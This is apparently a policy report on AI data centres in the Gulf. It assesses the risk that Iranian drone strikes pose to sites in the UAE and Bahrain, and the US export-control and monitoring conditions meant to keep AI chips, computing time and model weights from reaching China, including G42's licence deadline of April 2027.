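Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible", but that is too optimistic for a single valuable site. If each drone has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, Iran has an even chance of hitting a data centre at least once with 14 drones, and a 92 percent chance with 50. Dedicated defences that halved the share getting through would raise the number needed for an even chance to about 28, still a small part of what Iran fired. The calculation assumes that a data centre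 is as well defended as the average target and that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. If the official figures leave out some hits, the real chance of a hit is higher.

However, one drone hit would not destroy a campus. The other buildings could keep running unless the drone also knocked out a substation or cooling plant that they share. Spreading the sites out reduces the risk of such shared failures, but not the number of drones that get through. It may also increase the cost of stopping drones, because every site needs its own defences or has to rely on national ones.

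Spreading data centers across several sites would also give up some of what made Abu Dhabi attractive. The government had promised to bring five gigawatts of electricity to one place, and now it would have to connect several places. Smaller sites would still suit companies that run finished models for users, but not those that want to train a frontier model.

### Did American data centres bring American protection?

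Before the war, some observers thought that AI deals might help keep the United States committed to the Gulf's defence. If American companies depended on data centres in Abu Dhabi, an attack there would also hurt the United States, which would give Washington a reason to defend the city. Iran would then be less likely to attack it, because it would expect an American response.

Iran struck American data centres on the second day of the war, and its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran also declared other US-linked technology companies in the region legitimate targets.

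The known damage fits that explanation. DW reports that between 35 and 58 data centres operate in the UAE, but the ones Iran is known to have damaged belonged to Amazon. Iran therefore probably chose them at least partly because they were American. The evidence is not conclusive, because Iran may have invented the motive after the attacks and local companies may not have disclosed damage to their own sites.

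Iran would probably have attacked the UAE even without American data centres there, though the data centres seem to have influenced where in the Gulf it aimed. The four data-centre strikes in March and April made up about 1 percent of the roughly 400 hits that Soliman counts. Iran also hit a five-star resort in Dubai, and the American bases would have been targets in any case.

The American part in the defence is harder to separate from the Gulf states' own. The Gulf states fired many of the interceptors themselves, largely from systems bought from the United States. American forces were stationed in both countries long before the AI deals. Neither government has published a promise to defend a particular data centre. Soliman writes that the existing defences were not designed with huge AI sites as a main priority, and that the Gulf states and their American partners have yet to choose between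 dedicated batteries around each cluster and better national coverage. Amazon's sites in Bahrain, which hosts an American naval headquarters, were damaged again in April and July.

The war also raised doubts about the wider American security guarantee, and by late June Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in it, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). Just Security argued that the Gulf monarchies were suffering the consequences of a war the United States had chosen to start. If they tried to prevent it, more than a trillion dollars of promised investment and a shared AI campus had not given them enough influence to do so.

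Supporters of the protection argument could reply that the war tested it on ordinary cloud services, before Stargate UAE was running. The United States might defend a gigawatt of OpenAI's computing more vigorously than a site that handled food deliveries. But OpenAI is unlikely to depend on Abu Dhabi enough to give the United States that motive. If it can serve its users from Texas during an attack, the United States has little reason to fight for the site. OpenAI would also have a strong reason to keep any work it could not move out of Iran's range.

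### What a vulnerable site is worth as payment

A data centre in the Gulf is still useful to an American company, but the host now has to offer more. Someone must pay for interceptors, concrete, spare capacity and insurance. Even under fairly mild wartime assumptions, these costs and the delays make a UAE site worth less than an American one, and the company can respond by building elsewhere.

Amazon depends less on the Gulf than the Gulf does on Amazon, because it has plenty of other places to build. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and announced about $18 billion of data-centre projects in Louisiana alone, Haranas reports. The Louisiana projects exceed the $15.2 billion Microsoft has announced for the UAE through 2029. Even so, Amazon says it remains committed to customers in the UAE and Bahrain and is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE.

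By mid-September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus, where it planned eventually to take 20 percent of the capacity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The Journal described the deal as apparently stalled, but OpenAI told Reuters the same week that it was making "good progress" with the UAE. G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were therefore putting up buildings for a tenant that was not yet obliged to pay rent. The war may not be the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI could have been holding out for a better price.

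Soliman thinks the Gulf's position is stronger than this suggests. He argues that its capital, energy and geography are the same as before the war, and that states often invest more in an important industry when someone threatens it. He cites Ukraine's defence companies, South Korea's industrial drive in the 1970s and Taiwan's chipmakers. These examples explain well why Gulf governments would persist, but they explain less well why foreign companies would stay. Taiwan's customers stayed because they could not get the same chips anywhere else, whereas computing power from Abu Dhabi is much the same as computing power from Ohio.

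So far the evidence supports his view of the governments. In May the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said "we're doubling down on it" about American technology, and the first chips for G42 arrived that month. Satellite images showed that work on Stargate UAE continued during the fighting, and Nagraj reported in December that the first two buildings were complete. The Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead. In Saudi Arabia, Humain signed new customers in October.

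Most of these projects rely on Gulf state money or began before the war. American cloud companies were more cautious. In May, according to Soliman, they had said little about their plans and some were waiting to see what happened. His industry sources expected projects to pick up quickly once the outlook was clearer. He thought much would depend on a lasting agreement between Washington and Tehran, which the two governments had still not reached in December. Many existing agreements reduce the companies' risk by having the Gulf states provide the capital.

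The war has also made capital more attractive than land as something to trade for access to frontier AI. Iranian drones can't reach a data centre that MGX finances in the United States or France, and Just Security expects such foreign investments to remain more attractive than building at home. These investments earn a return and goodwill in Washington, but they don't give the UAE computing power on its own soil, which was the purpose of the campus.

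American companies can sell AI to the Gulf without putting more chips there. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements on a visit to Abu Dhabi at the start of November. They cover energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

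## Security conditions on chips in the Gulf

American officials fear that AI chips in the Gulf could help China. A buyer could secretly ship the chips on (diversion), a Chinese company could rent them over a network (remote access), or a spy could copy the weights of an American model that runs on them. By mid-2026 Washington had conditions meant to prevent all three. They work best against diversion, because chips can be counted, and worst against the theft of weights, which only requires copying a file. The conditions also give the US government information about what happens inside Emirati and Saudi data centres.

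### How chips, computing time and weights could leak

Diversion is easiest before the chips reach a data centre. A front company can order servers and resell them, or a distributor can reroute a shipment at a busy port. After installation, large numbers of chips are hard to move unnoticed. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne, needs liquid cooling and draws about 140 kilowatts. The 35,000 chips in G42's licence would fill nearly 490 racks. An inspector could count those in a day, and the loss of even fifty racks would show up on the electricity meter. But a thief could remove single trays of chips, so inspectors also need to check serial numbers or get a signal from the chips.

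Remote access lets customers use chips without moving them. A Chinese developer might set up a company in a third country, rent a few thousand chips in that company's name, train a model and download the result. The data centre's operator can see the account, the payments and the long, steady load typical of training, but it may not know who owns the customer. Officials in Washington learn of the activity only if the operator tells them or they have their own source.

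Theft of model weights can be almost invisible, because an administrator with the right access, or a hacker who has stolen it, can copy the files and leave the originals in place. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief still needs chips to run the model but avoids the cost of training it. Unlike a foreign hacker, the host government can also send police into the building.

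| Risk | What China would gain | How visible it is | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Hardware | Hard to hide after installation, easier in transit | Inspections, serial numbers, location checks |
| Remote access | Computing time, and any model trained with it | The operator sees the use but perhaps not the real customer | Customer checks, usage logs, limits on Chinese clients |
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Possibly nothing until the copy turns up | Encryption, isolated servers, staff screening |

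### American operators, customer checks and reports

The best-documented safeguard is Microsoft's arrangement with G42. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, says Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside data centres that G42 owns. Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of the building. Under the companies' 2024 assurance agreement, a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The US government therefore has leverage over this part of G42's computing through Microsoft, which has to obey US law and could cut off a customer.

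The agreement covers only what Microsoft operates. In October 2025 Chavez found no published equivalent for Stargate UAE, Amazon's planned site with Humain or Humain's own Nvidia data centres. American companies are due to operate Stargate UAE and the Amazon site, but Humain runs its Nvidia data centres itself, so the US government depends on Humain's staff to notice a suspicious customer there.

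Operators check customers before giving them access. G42 agreed to exclude Chinese entities from the Microsoft environment, and it checks its business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties. Checking the list stops companies already on it, but not new shell companies. To catch those, the operator has to find out who owns the customer, who pays the bills and what the computing is for.

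The Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025 on condition that the companies meet security and reporting requirements. A month earlier, Chavez had expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require detailed logs and give American inspectors access to the sites. Export licences are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of this the department included. Under a reporting requirement, US officials see only what the company records and hands over, so reporting works best when inspectors can check the reports against the machines.

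BIS has an export control officer in the UAE for such work, according to the Federal Register text of its July 2026 rule. But BIS has limited capacity. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion from January 2025, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centres abroad, without a record of where they and their chips were, to looking for a needle in a haystack. Such checks are easier in the Gulf than in most places because the large buyers are few and well known.

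### G42's monitoring arrangements

G42 keeps its American chips under what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and controls for its data centres. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments and in line with US cybersecurity standards. Under this system, the company screens staff, restricts who can enter the buildings or log in, records activity and separates regulated computing from other work.

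Semafor reported in October 2025 that G42 used only Western hardware and did not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centres. G42 also physically separated the computers from the security cameras and cooling equipment, so that a hacker could not get in through a badly protected camera. Sensors and software tracked activity in real time, and an unusual rise in computing could alert G42 that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

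These controls address all the main risks to some degree, and the isolation and staff screening are particularly useful against theft of model weights. But G42 does the monitoring, so American officials would learn of a problem from G42 or by inspecting the site.

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced its "intent" to build a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously verify where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He called it a voluntary pilot that "could allow American policymakers to have total transparency and assurance" about G42's clusters, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026). If it worked, he said, it might spread to other members of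 Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and mineral supply chains.

Helberg also said G42 would "track every token on their cluster", according to the UAE Embassy. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. It is unclear whether American officials would see the text itself or only how much each customer had processed. A count would help them notice an unauthorised training run. Access to the text would also let them see what Emirati ministries and companies were asking their models.

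"Total transparency" overstates what the system could reveal, even if everything works. It could show that a rack had moved or that an unapproved account was using it, but it could not identify the Chinese owner behind an approved shell company unless somebody had already traced the ownership. A log of chip use might also miss an administrator who copied model weights onto a drive. G42's announcement describes a way to monitor the chips but no way to turn them off. To stop a suspicious customer, Washington would have to ask G42 or the American operator to act, and could threaten to withhold further chips if they refused.

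The two governments discussed the plan on 26 March 2026, at the first interagency meeting of the working group they had promised to set up within 30 days of the May 2025 agreement. Helberg chaired it with the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi. UAE Preferred, a site promoting economic ties between the two countries, published the State Department's statement in full. In it, officials described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational" and a "gold-standard framework", but said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture.

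When G42 announced the November 2025 licence, it had already written as if the common operating picture existed, saying that the approval built on one "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". The company may have meant a shared understanding between the governments rather than a monitoring system. The UAE Embassy's overview, last updated in or after August 2026, describes the common operating picture as a pilot but lists its functions as though they were all running.

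| Safeguard | Latest known status | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| American operators | Microsoft's service is running; Oracle and OpenAI are due to operate Stargate UAE | The companies |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Operating by March 2026 | G42 and the State Department |
| Common operating picture | In a pilot | The UAE Embassy |
| BIS export control officer | Present in the UAE by July 2026 | BIS |

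None of the public statements about G42's system cites an independent audit. The State Department's praise carries some weight because American officials can ask G42 for evidence that outsiders never see, but those officials also wanted the sales to go ahead. When a Democratic congresswoman asked about G42's past ties to China, Helberg replied that G42 had severed them "to the best of his knowledge" and that US officials had done "very thorough due diligence". He added that the Emirati government had taken "verifiable steps" whenever Washington raised concerns. He did not say what those concerns were, so his assurance is hard to check.

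### Evidence of smuggling and remote use

China has obtained restricted chips through other countries. US prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases, including some over Nvidia chips that allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, a member promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced chips to report their location and companies to alert the government when they detected diversion (U.S. Congress, 2025). But the member's example was DeepSeek's alleged use of American models' output to train its own models, which requires no smuggled chips and which a location check would not detect.

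In the Federal Register text of the July rule, BIS wrote that it worked with Emirati authorities to stop "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's favourable status and transport links. Huge volumes of goods pass through the UAE, and a box of servers among them is much easier to divert than a rack installed at a guarded campus. So the greater risk of diversion may come from small importers rather than from G42, which American officials watch closely.

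In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and required most buyers there to apply for licences. No Gulf state is on the list. BIS had no need to add Saudi Arabia or the UAE, because Saudi buyers already needed licences, as did every Emirati buyer without special approval.

The evidence of remote access is much stronger, though the best-known cases are from elsewhere in Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, which they accessed remotely. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 more through a Japanese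 provider. Neither arrangement required smuggling, and together they cover about half as many chips as G42's licence allows.

This was possible because BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS could have attached conditions on cloud use to its chip licences but historically had not. The UAE seems to be an exception, because the 2024 licence for Microsoft's Emirati data centre included limits on Chinese access, according to Chavez. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips more easily in Indonesia than in Abu Dhabi.

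Chinese-owned companies abroad may also have bought chips outright. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS dropped that rule four months later, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

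Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the gap may have lasted 18 months, but that Trump officials disputed whether it ever existed. Eighteen months looks too long, because the guidance came less than 17 months after the Diffusion Rule and about a year after BIS stopped enforcing it. The confusion mattered less in the Gulf than elsewhere because, until July 2026, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in a Country Group for which every buyer of advanced chips needed a licence, regardless of who owned the buyer.

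The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced chips worldwide on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

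The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or at most about four racks of GB300s. That is less than 1 percent of the computing power in G42's 2025 licence. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing one large customer among several buildings. Operators that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule does not cover systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese shopping or social media company can still rent chips for those.

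The new remote-access rule applies to G42, even though G42 no longer needs a licence to buy chips, because BIS put the rule in part 744 of the regulations. BIS had noted in July that its approval of named Emirati buyers did not override the controls in that part. A limit on Chinese customers that had depended on confidential licences is now public law. However, the November rule removed the export-control category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. BIS had never enforced that category, so protection against theft still depends mainly on the companies' own security.

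### Sell with conditions, or refuse?

American critics doubt that any conditions are strong enough for the number of chips involved. The House Select Committee on China compared advanced chips to uranium in a letter on AI policy and insisted that the UAE deal preserve American leadership. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July 2026 easing and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Critics can also argue that the common operating picture is only "voluntary". G42 proposed it while seeking more chips, and may be less eager to maintain it after getting them.

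Officials also have an incentive not to report a serious violation, because reporting it would put the UAE's promised investment at risk. At the same hearing where Helberg assured Congress about G42's security, he called the UAE an "incredibly important partner" that had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion.

Supporters of the sales reply that refusing to sell would send Gulf buyers to China. Microsoft and Nvidia used this argument against the Biden-era rules (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). G42 (2026) reports that in January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, described the UAE and G42 as critical partners in the competition with China. Chavez warned that time for such partnerships might be running out as Chinese chips and cloud services improved. If Abu Dhabi built on Huawei's chips, Washington would also lose information about what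 happened there, since Huawei would have no reason to report to BIS.

The argument was weak in 2025, when Huawei could offer the UAE only a few thousand older chips. It gets stronger as Chinese production grows, but it is a better argument for selling chips than for selling them on easy terms. As long as G42 has no comparable Chinese offer, Washington can ask for inspections, logs and American operators without much risk of losing the customer.

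The Trump administration made strict conditions on chips in the Gulf harder to justify when it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Members of both parties objected to the decision, although the H200 is less powerful than the Blackwell chips going to Abu Dhabi. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to smuggle chips out of the UAE, though it may still want the newer Blackwells.

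### What monitoring costs the host

The drawback of these conditions for the UAE is that a foreign government may learn who uses computers on its soil and for what. Even a simple record of usage could show that the defence ministry had begun training a model or that a state company had doubled its demand. The UAE already saw Cloud Act subpoenas as a threat to its control over its data, and the common operating picture could give Washington some information without a subpoena. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists this monitoring among several concessions G42 has made to keep buying chips.

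In the March statement, American officials called their commitment to supply chips "ironclad", but added that it depended on "demonstrable security compliance". Emirati officials promised to align more closely with American technology and standards while "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". The UAE can still make its own decisions, but it would lose access to the chips if those decisions broke the security conditions.

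Washington may also be able to halt some of the computing, most quickly through the companies that operate the chips. If the US government ordered Oracle, Microsoft or OpenAI to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi, the company would have to obey, and the chips would sit idle unless a new operator took over. A cluster that G42 ran alone would be harder to stop, because the existing machines would keep working for a while even if the United States withheld spare parts, software updates and future chips.

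American export law applies to more than new sales. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Crowell & Moring. The guidance came amid doubts about whether some past sales had needed a licence, but it implies that BIS thought it could have told operators to stop. In the November rule, issued four months after the UAE gained its higher status in the export-control system, the Commerce Department threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status.

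Congress may add to these powers. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over cloud computing. The House version also covers software services, so it could let BIS control foreigners' access to American AI models, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

Gulf companies nevertheless sell their computing as "sovereign". In January 2026 G42 launched "Digital Embassies", a scheme for governments to run AI on computers in other countries while keeping "full legal authority" over their data and systems (G42, 2026). A treaty or contract may well protect such a customer from Emirati courts, but the chips would remain subject to American export rules. If G42 runs the service in its monitored clusters, the customer's usage may also appear in records that the US government can see.

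Saudi officials have called Humain's Nvidia data centres a sovereign asset for training national models. That claim is stronger there than at the Amazon site, because Humain owns and runs the machines, while Amazon will control the cloud software at its own site. But the Nvidia chips also come with American conditions. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the company has agreed with the US not to let Chinese companies train frontier models on its chips. Chavez calls this arrangement "hybrid" sovereignty, in which the Gulf states own and host the infrastructure while American companies and regulators keep control of critical parts.

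How much sovereignty a government keeps depends on what it wants to do. It can fairly easily keep data in the country by using local buildings and staff. It cannot choose customers freely while Washington can object to them. Whether it could keep using AI after a quarrel with the United States depends on both the hardware and the model. A Saudi ministry that ran a model with published weights on Humain's chips could probably carry on for a few years, until the hardware wore out or fell too far behind. A ministry that used OpenAI's models at Stargate UAE would lose access when OpenAI closed its account.

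## Chips without a licence until April 2027

G42 has been able to import advanced AI chips without an export licence since 10 July 2026, but its permission ends on 6 April 2027. BIS granted the permission in a rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which receives the most favourable treatment under US export rules. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the international regimes that coordinate export controls, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export certain military items*. But BIS kept its chip controls on most Emirati buyers, and told G42 to become a US company by April or apply again.

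### Who may receive chips

The UAE's move from Group D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for most chip buyers, so BIS wrote a special provision to keep it in force. Chips still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

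For the most advanced chips, this requirement comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing but had not removed from the regulations (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). BIS could therefore still enforce this part of the rule against Emirati buyers.

| Receiver in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods without a licence? | End date |
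|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises to review applications favourably | No | None |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and others not on the list | No | No | Not applicable |

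The third column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for some military goods, satellites and civilian goods with military uses. American companies on the list can use it, for example, to import thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

The list includes G42, Oracle and OpenAI, which are all the companies Stargate UAE needs on it. If G42's approval lapsed, Oracle or OpenAI could still import chips for the same buildings, because their approvals have no end date. The April deadline is therefore a bigger risk to G42's ownership of future chips than to the campus.

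The rule lets a ministry import its own cluster but excludes state-owned companies such as e&. It also excludes government contractors, so a ministry cannot pass its exemption on to a company that works for it. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the eight American companies but only specific parts of G42, which do not include its data-centre company, Khazna. That should matter little as long as Khazna provides the building and an approved company takes delivery of the chips.

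G42 cannot freely resell what it imports. Selling a rack to an Emirati bank would require a licence, even if the rack stayed in the country. The rule is less clear about a bank that only rents computing time from G42. BIS has long treated renting differently from exporting, so the bank probably doesn't count as an end user.

MGX's position is weaker than the headlines suggested. The promise to the company is one sentence in a 17-page document, and Morgan Lewis notes that it does not appear in the regulation itself. MGX still needs a licence for each purchase. But the promise gives BIS a way to favour an Emirati company without adding it to the list, and BIS could do the same for others.

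Companies that want to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider each applicant's ability to comply with export controls and its record of doing so, but Latham & Watkins found no instructions on what an application should contain.

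### The reasons for the upgrade

BIS gave mainly military reasons. In the Federal Register text, it credited the UAE with important help in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran that began in February 2026. It did not say what the help was. BIS also cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States. Only India had held that status before the UAE received it in September 2024.

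The economic reasons were trade and investment. BIS called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. BIS added in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

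The war explains the military part of the upgrade better than the part about G42. For example, the rule ends restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes, an obvious reward for a wartime partner. But BIS tied the chip exemptions to the May 2025 campus agreement. TNW, citing The Wall Street Journal, links the exemptions to the war, reporting that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

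Just Security objects that the United States got little in return, since the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on China or Russia. The UAE could answer that it had already supported the war, removed Chinese equipment from G42 and let American officials monitor G42's chips. The United States also still requires G42 to become a US company or reapply to keep its exemption.

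The exemption spares G42 waiting and uncertainty more than paperwork. BIS expects the new licence exceptions to save exporters about 50 applications a year, and values the time saved at $950. G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers, then waited nearly two years for a licence for 35,000 GB300s. It can now place an order without waiting for BIS, and the rule has no publicly stated limit on quantity, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) noted.

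### Which controls ended and which remain

Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025. These were licence conditions, so they do not apply to chips that G42 imports under the exemption. It is unclear whether they still apply to chips G42 bought under the old licence, because the licence is confidential.

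The exemption covers only chips sent to the UAE or transferred within it. If G42 wants to put chips in Kenya or France, it has to follow the American rules for those countries. Just Security concludes that G42 now has "near-unfettered access" and can buy millions of chips for some of the world's biggest data centres, at home and abroad, but this goes too far for the data centres abroad.

Law firms emphasise the controls that remain. BIS stated that being on the approved list "does not overcome" part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain users and uses wherever they are. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company's office is in Abu Dhabi. According to Covington, the exporter also needs one if it knows somebody will use the chips to train a model for China's military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.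 Morgan Lewis adds that "knowing" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

Lawyers and critics disagree less than they seem to. G42 is still barred from helping the Chinese military, as the lawyers say. But part 744 consists mostly of prohibitions, whereas the old licences could also require G42 to report its activities. The US government has therefore lost some of its ability to detect violations, though it can still punish many of them.

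Just Security also warned in July that limits on remote access from China had disappeared along with the licences. This was a serious gap because the remaining rules on training models for Chinese companies mainly covered military and intelligence uses. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed much of the gap, but it did not restore the old reporting requirements, and BIS has few people to check for violations. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported in July that the head of BIS considered the agency's enforcement understaffed.

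G42 disputes the criticism. Talal Al Kaissi, now the chief executive of Core42, argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a good reason to keep its safeguards at least until April, because BIS will look at the company's record if G42 has to apply again. A permanent approval would weaken that incentive.

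### The deadline and its undefined condition

G42's approval lasts 270 days from 10 July 2026, when the rule took effect, until 6 April 2027, the date given in the regulation. Some law firms have published other dates. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April, which is 270 days after BIS published the rule on 14 July. Morgan Lewis wrote, evidently by mistake, that the approval expires 270 days after 6 April 2027.

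BIS writes in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for authorisation if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The regulation itself contains no such condition. A note under the list ends both approvals automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

This difference could matter to a buyer of G42's shares. Covington says the approvals expire unless the companies become American, which suggests that a sale would be enough. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says they expire unless BIS gives notice, which is closer to the regulation. A careful buyer would want that notice in writing before paying.

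The rule doesn't define "U.S. company", and the phrase could mean several things:

| Possible meaning | What G42 would have to do | Who could control G42 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in the United States | Register a new parent company there | Abu Dhabi |
| Headquartered in the United States | Move its main office and senior managers | Abu Dhabi |
| Mostly owned by Americans | Sell Americans more than half of its shares | Either, depending on voting rights |
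| Controlled by Americans | Let American shareholders choose most of the board | American shareholders |

Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the phrase to mean "U.S.-headquartered". This is plausible because BIS uses headquarters as a test elsewhere, including for Chinese companies. But BIS calls the eight American companies "U.S.-headquartered" in the same rule and could have used the same term for G42. For Chinese companies, BIS also looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered. By that test, G42 would not become American by opening a head office in Virginia under a holding company in Abu Dhabi.

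Other evidence suggests that the Trump administration wants American owners. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". If that is the agreement, registering a company in Delaware would not satisfy it. But BIS left the promise out of the rule, so officials can decide later how much change is enough, and a hostile administration could reject a larger change than a friendly one would accept.

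### G42 looks for American owners

On 15 July, five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. In early September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars.

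Bloomberg then reported that G42's executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States. According to TNW's summary of the story, G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. By early December, four months before the deadline, G42 had not announced a sale or a new American company.

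G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but Americans would have to invest much more to own a majority. If G42 were worth $20 billion and Americans owned 20 percent of it, they could reach 50 percent by buying $6 billion of shares from the Emirati owners. If G42 issued new shares instead, they would have to buy $12 billion worth, because new shares also increase the total. Only the sale of new shares would give G42 money for chips, since payment for existing shares would go to their current owners.

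Even if Americans owned most of the shares, Abu Dhabi could keep control through a special class of shares with extra votes. American investors might accept this if they mainly wanted profits, but it would give US officials less oversight than they presumably expect from American ownership. Officials would then have to decide whether a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati president's brother, counted as American because American investors owned most of it.

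Selling to one of the eight companies on the list might solve the problem more neatly, because their approvals cover their subsidiaries and have no end date. If Microsoft, for example, bought a majority of Core42, Core42 would presumably become an approved subsidiary without a further decision by BIS. There is no public sign that Microsoft wants to do this. It would take on data centres within range of Iranian missiles and responsibility for the conduct of a company with a history of Chinese connections.

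As a compromise, G42 could move its chips and cloud business into a new American company with American majority owners and keep its other businesses under Emirati control. The new company would not be on the list by name, so it would have to apply to BIS unless it was a subsidiary of one of the eight.

BIS created the list by regulation and can change it the same way, so even Microsoft's approval lasts only as long as the government allows. TNW's argument that American ownership would turn "a licence into a property right" therefore overstates how safe an American-owned G42 would be. An approval without an end date is still worth much more than one that expires in April, because officials would have to act to revoke it.

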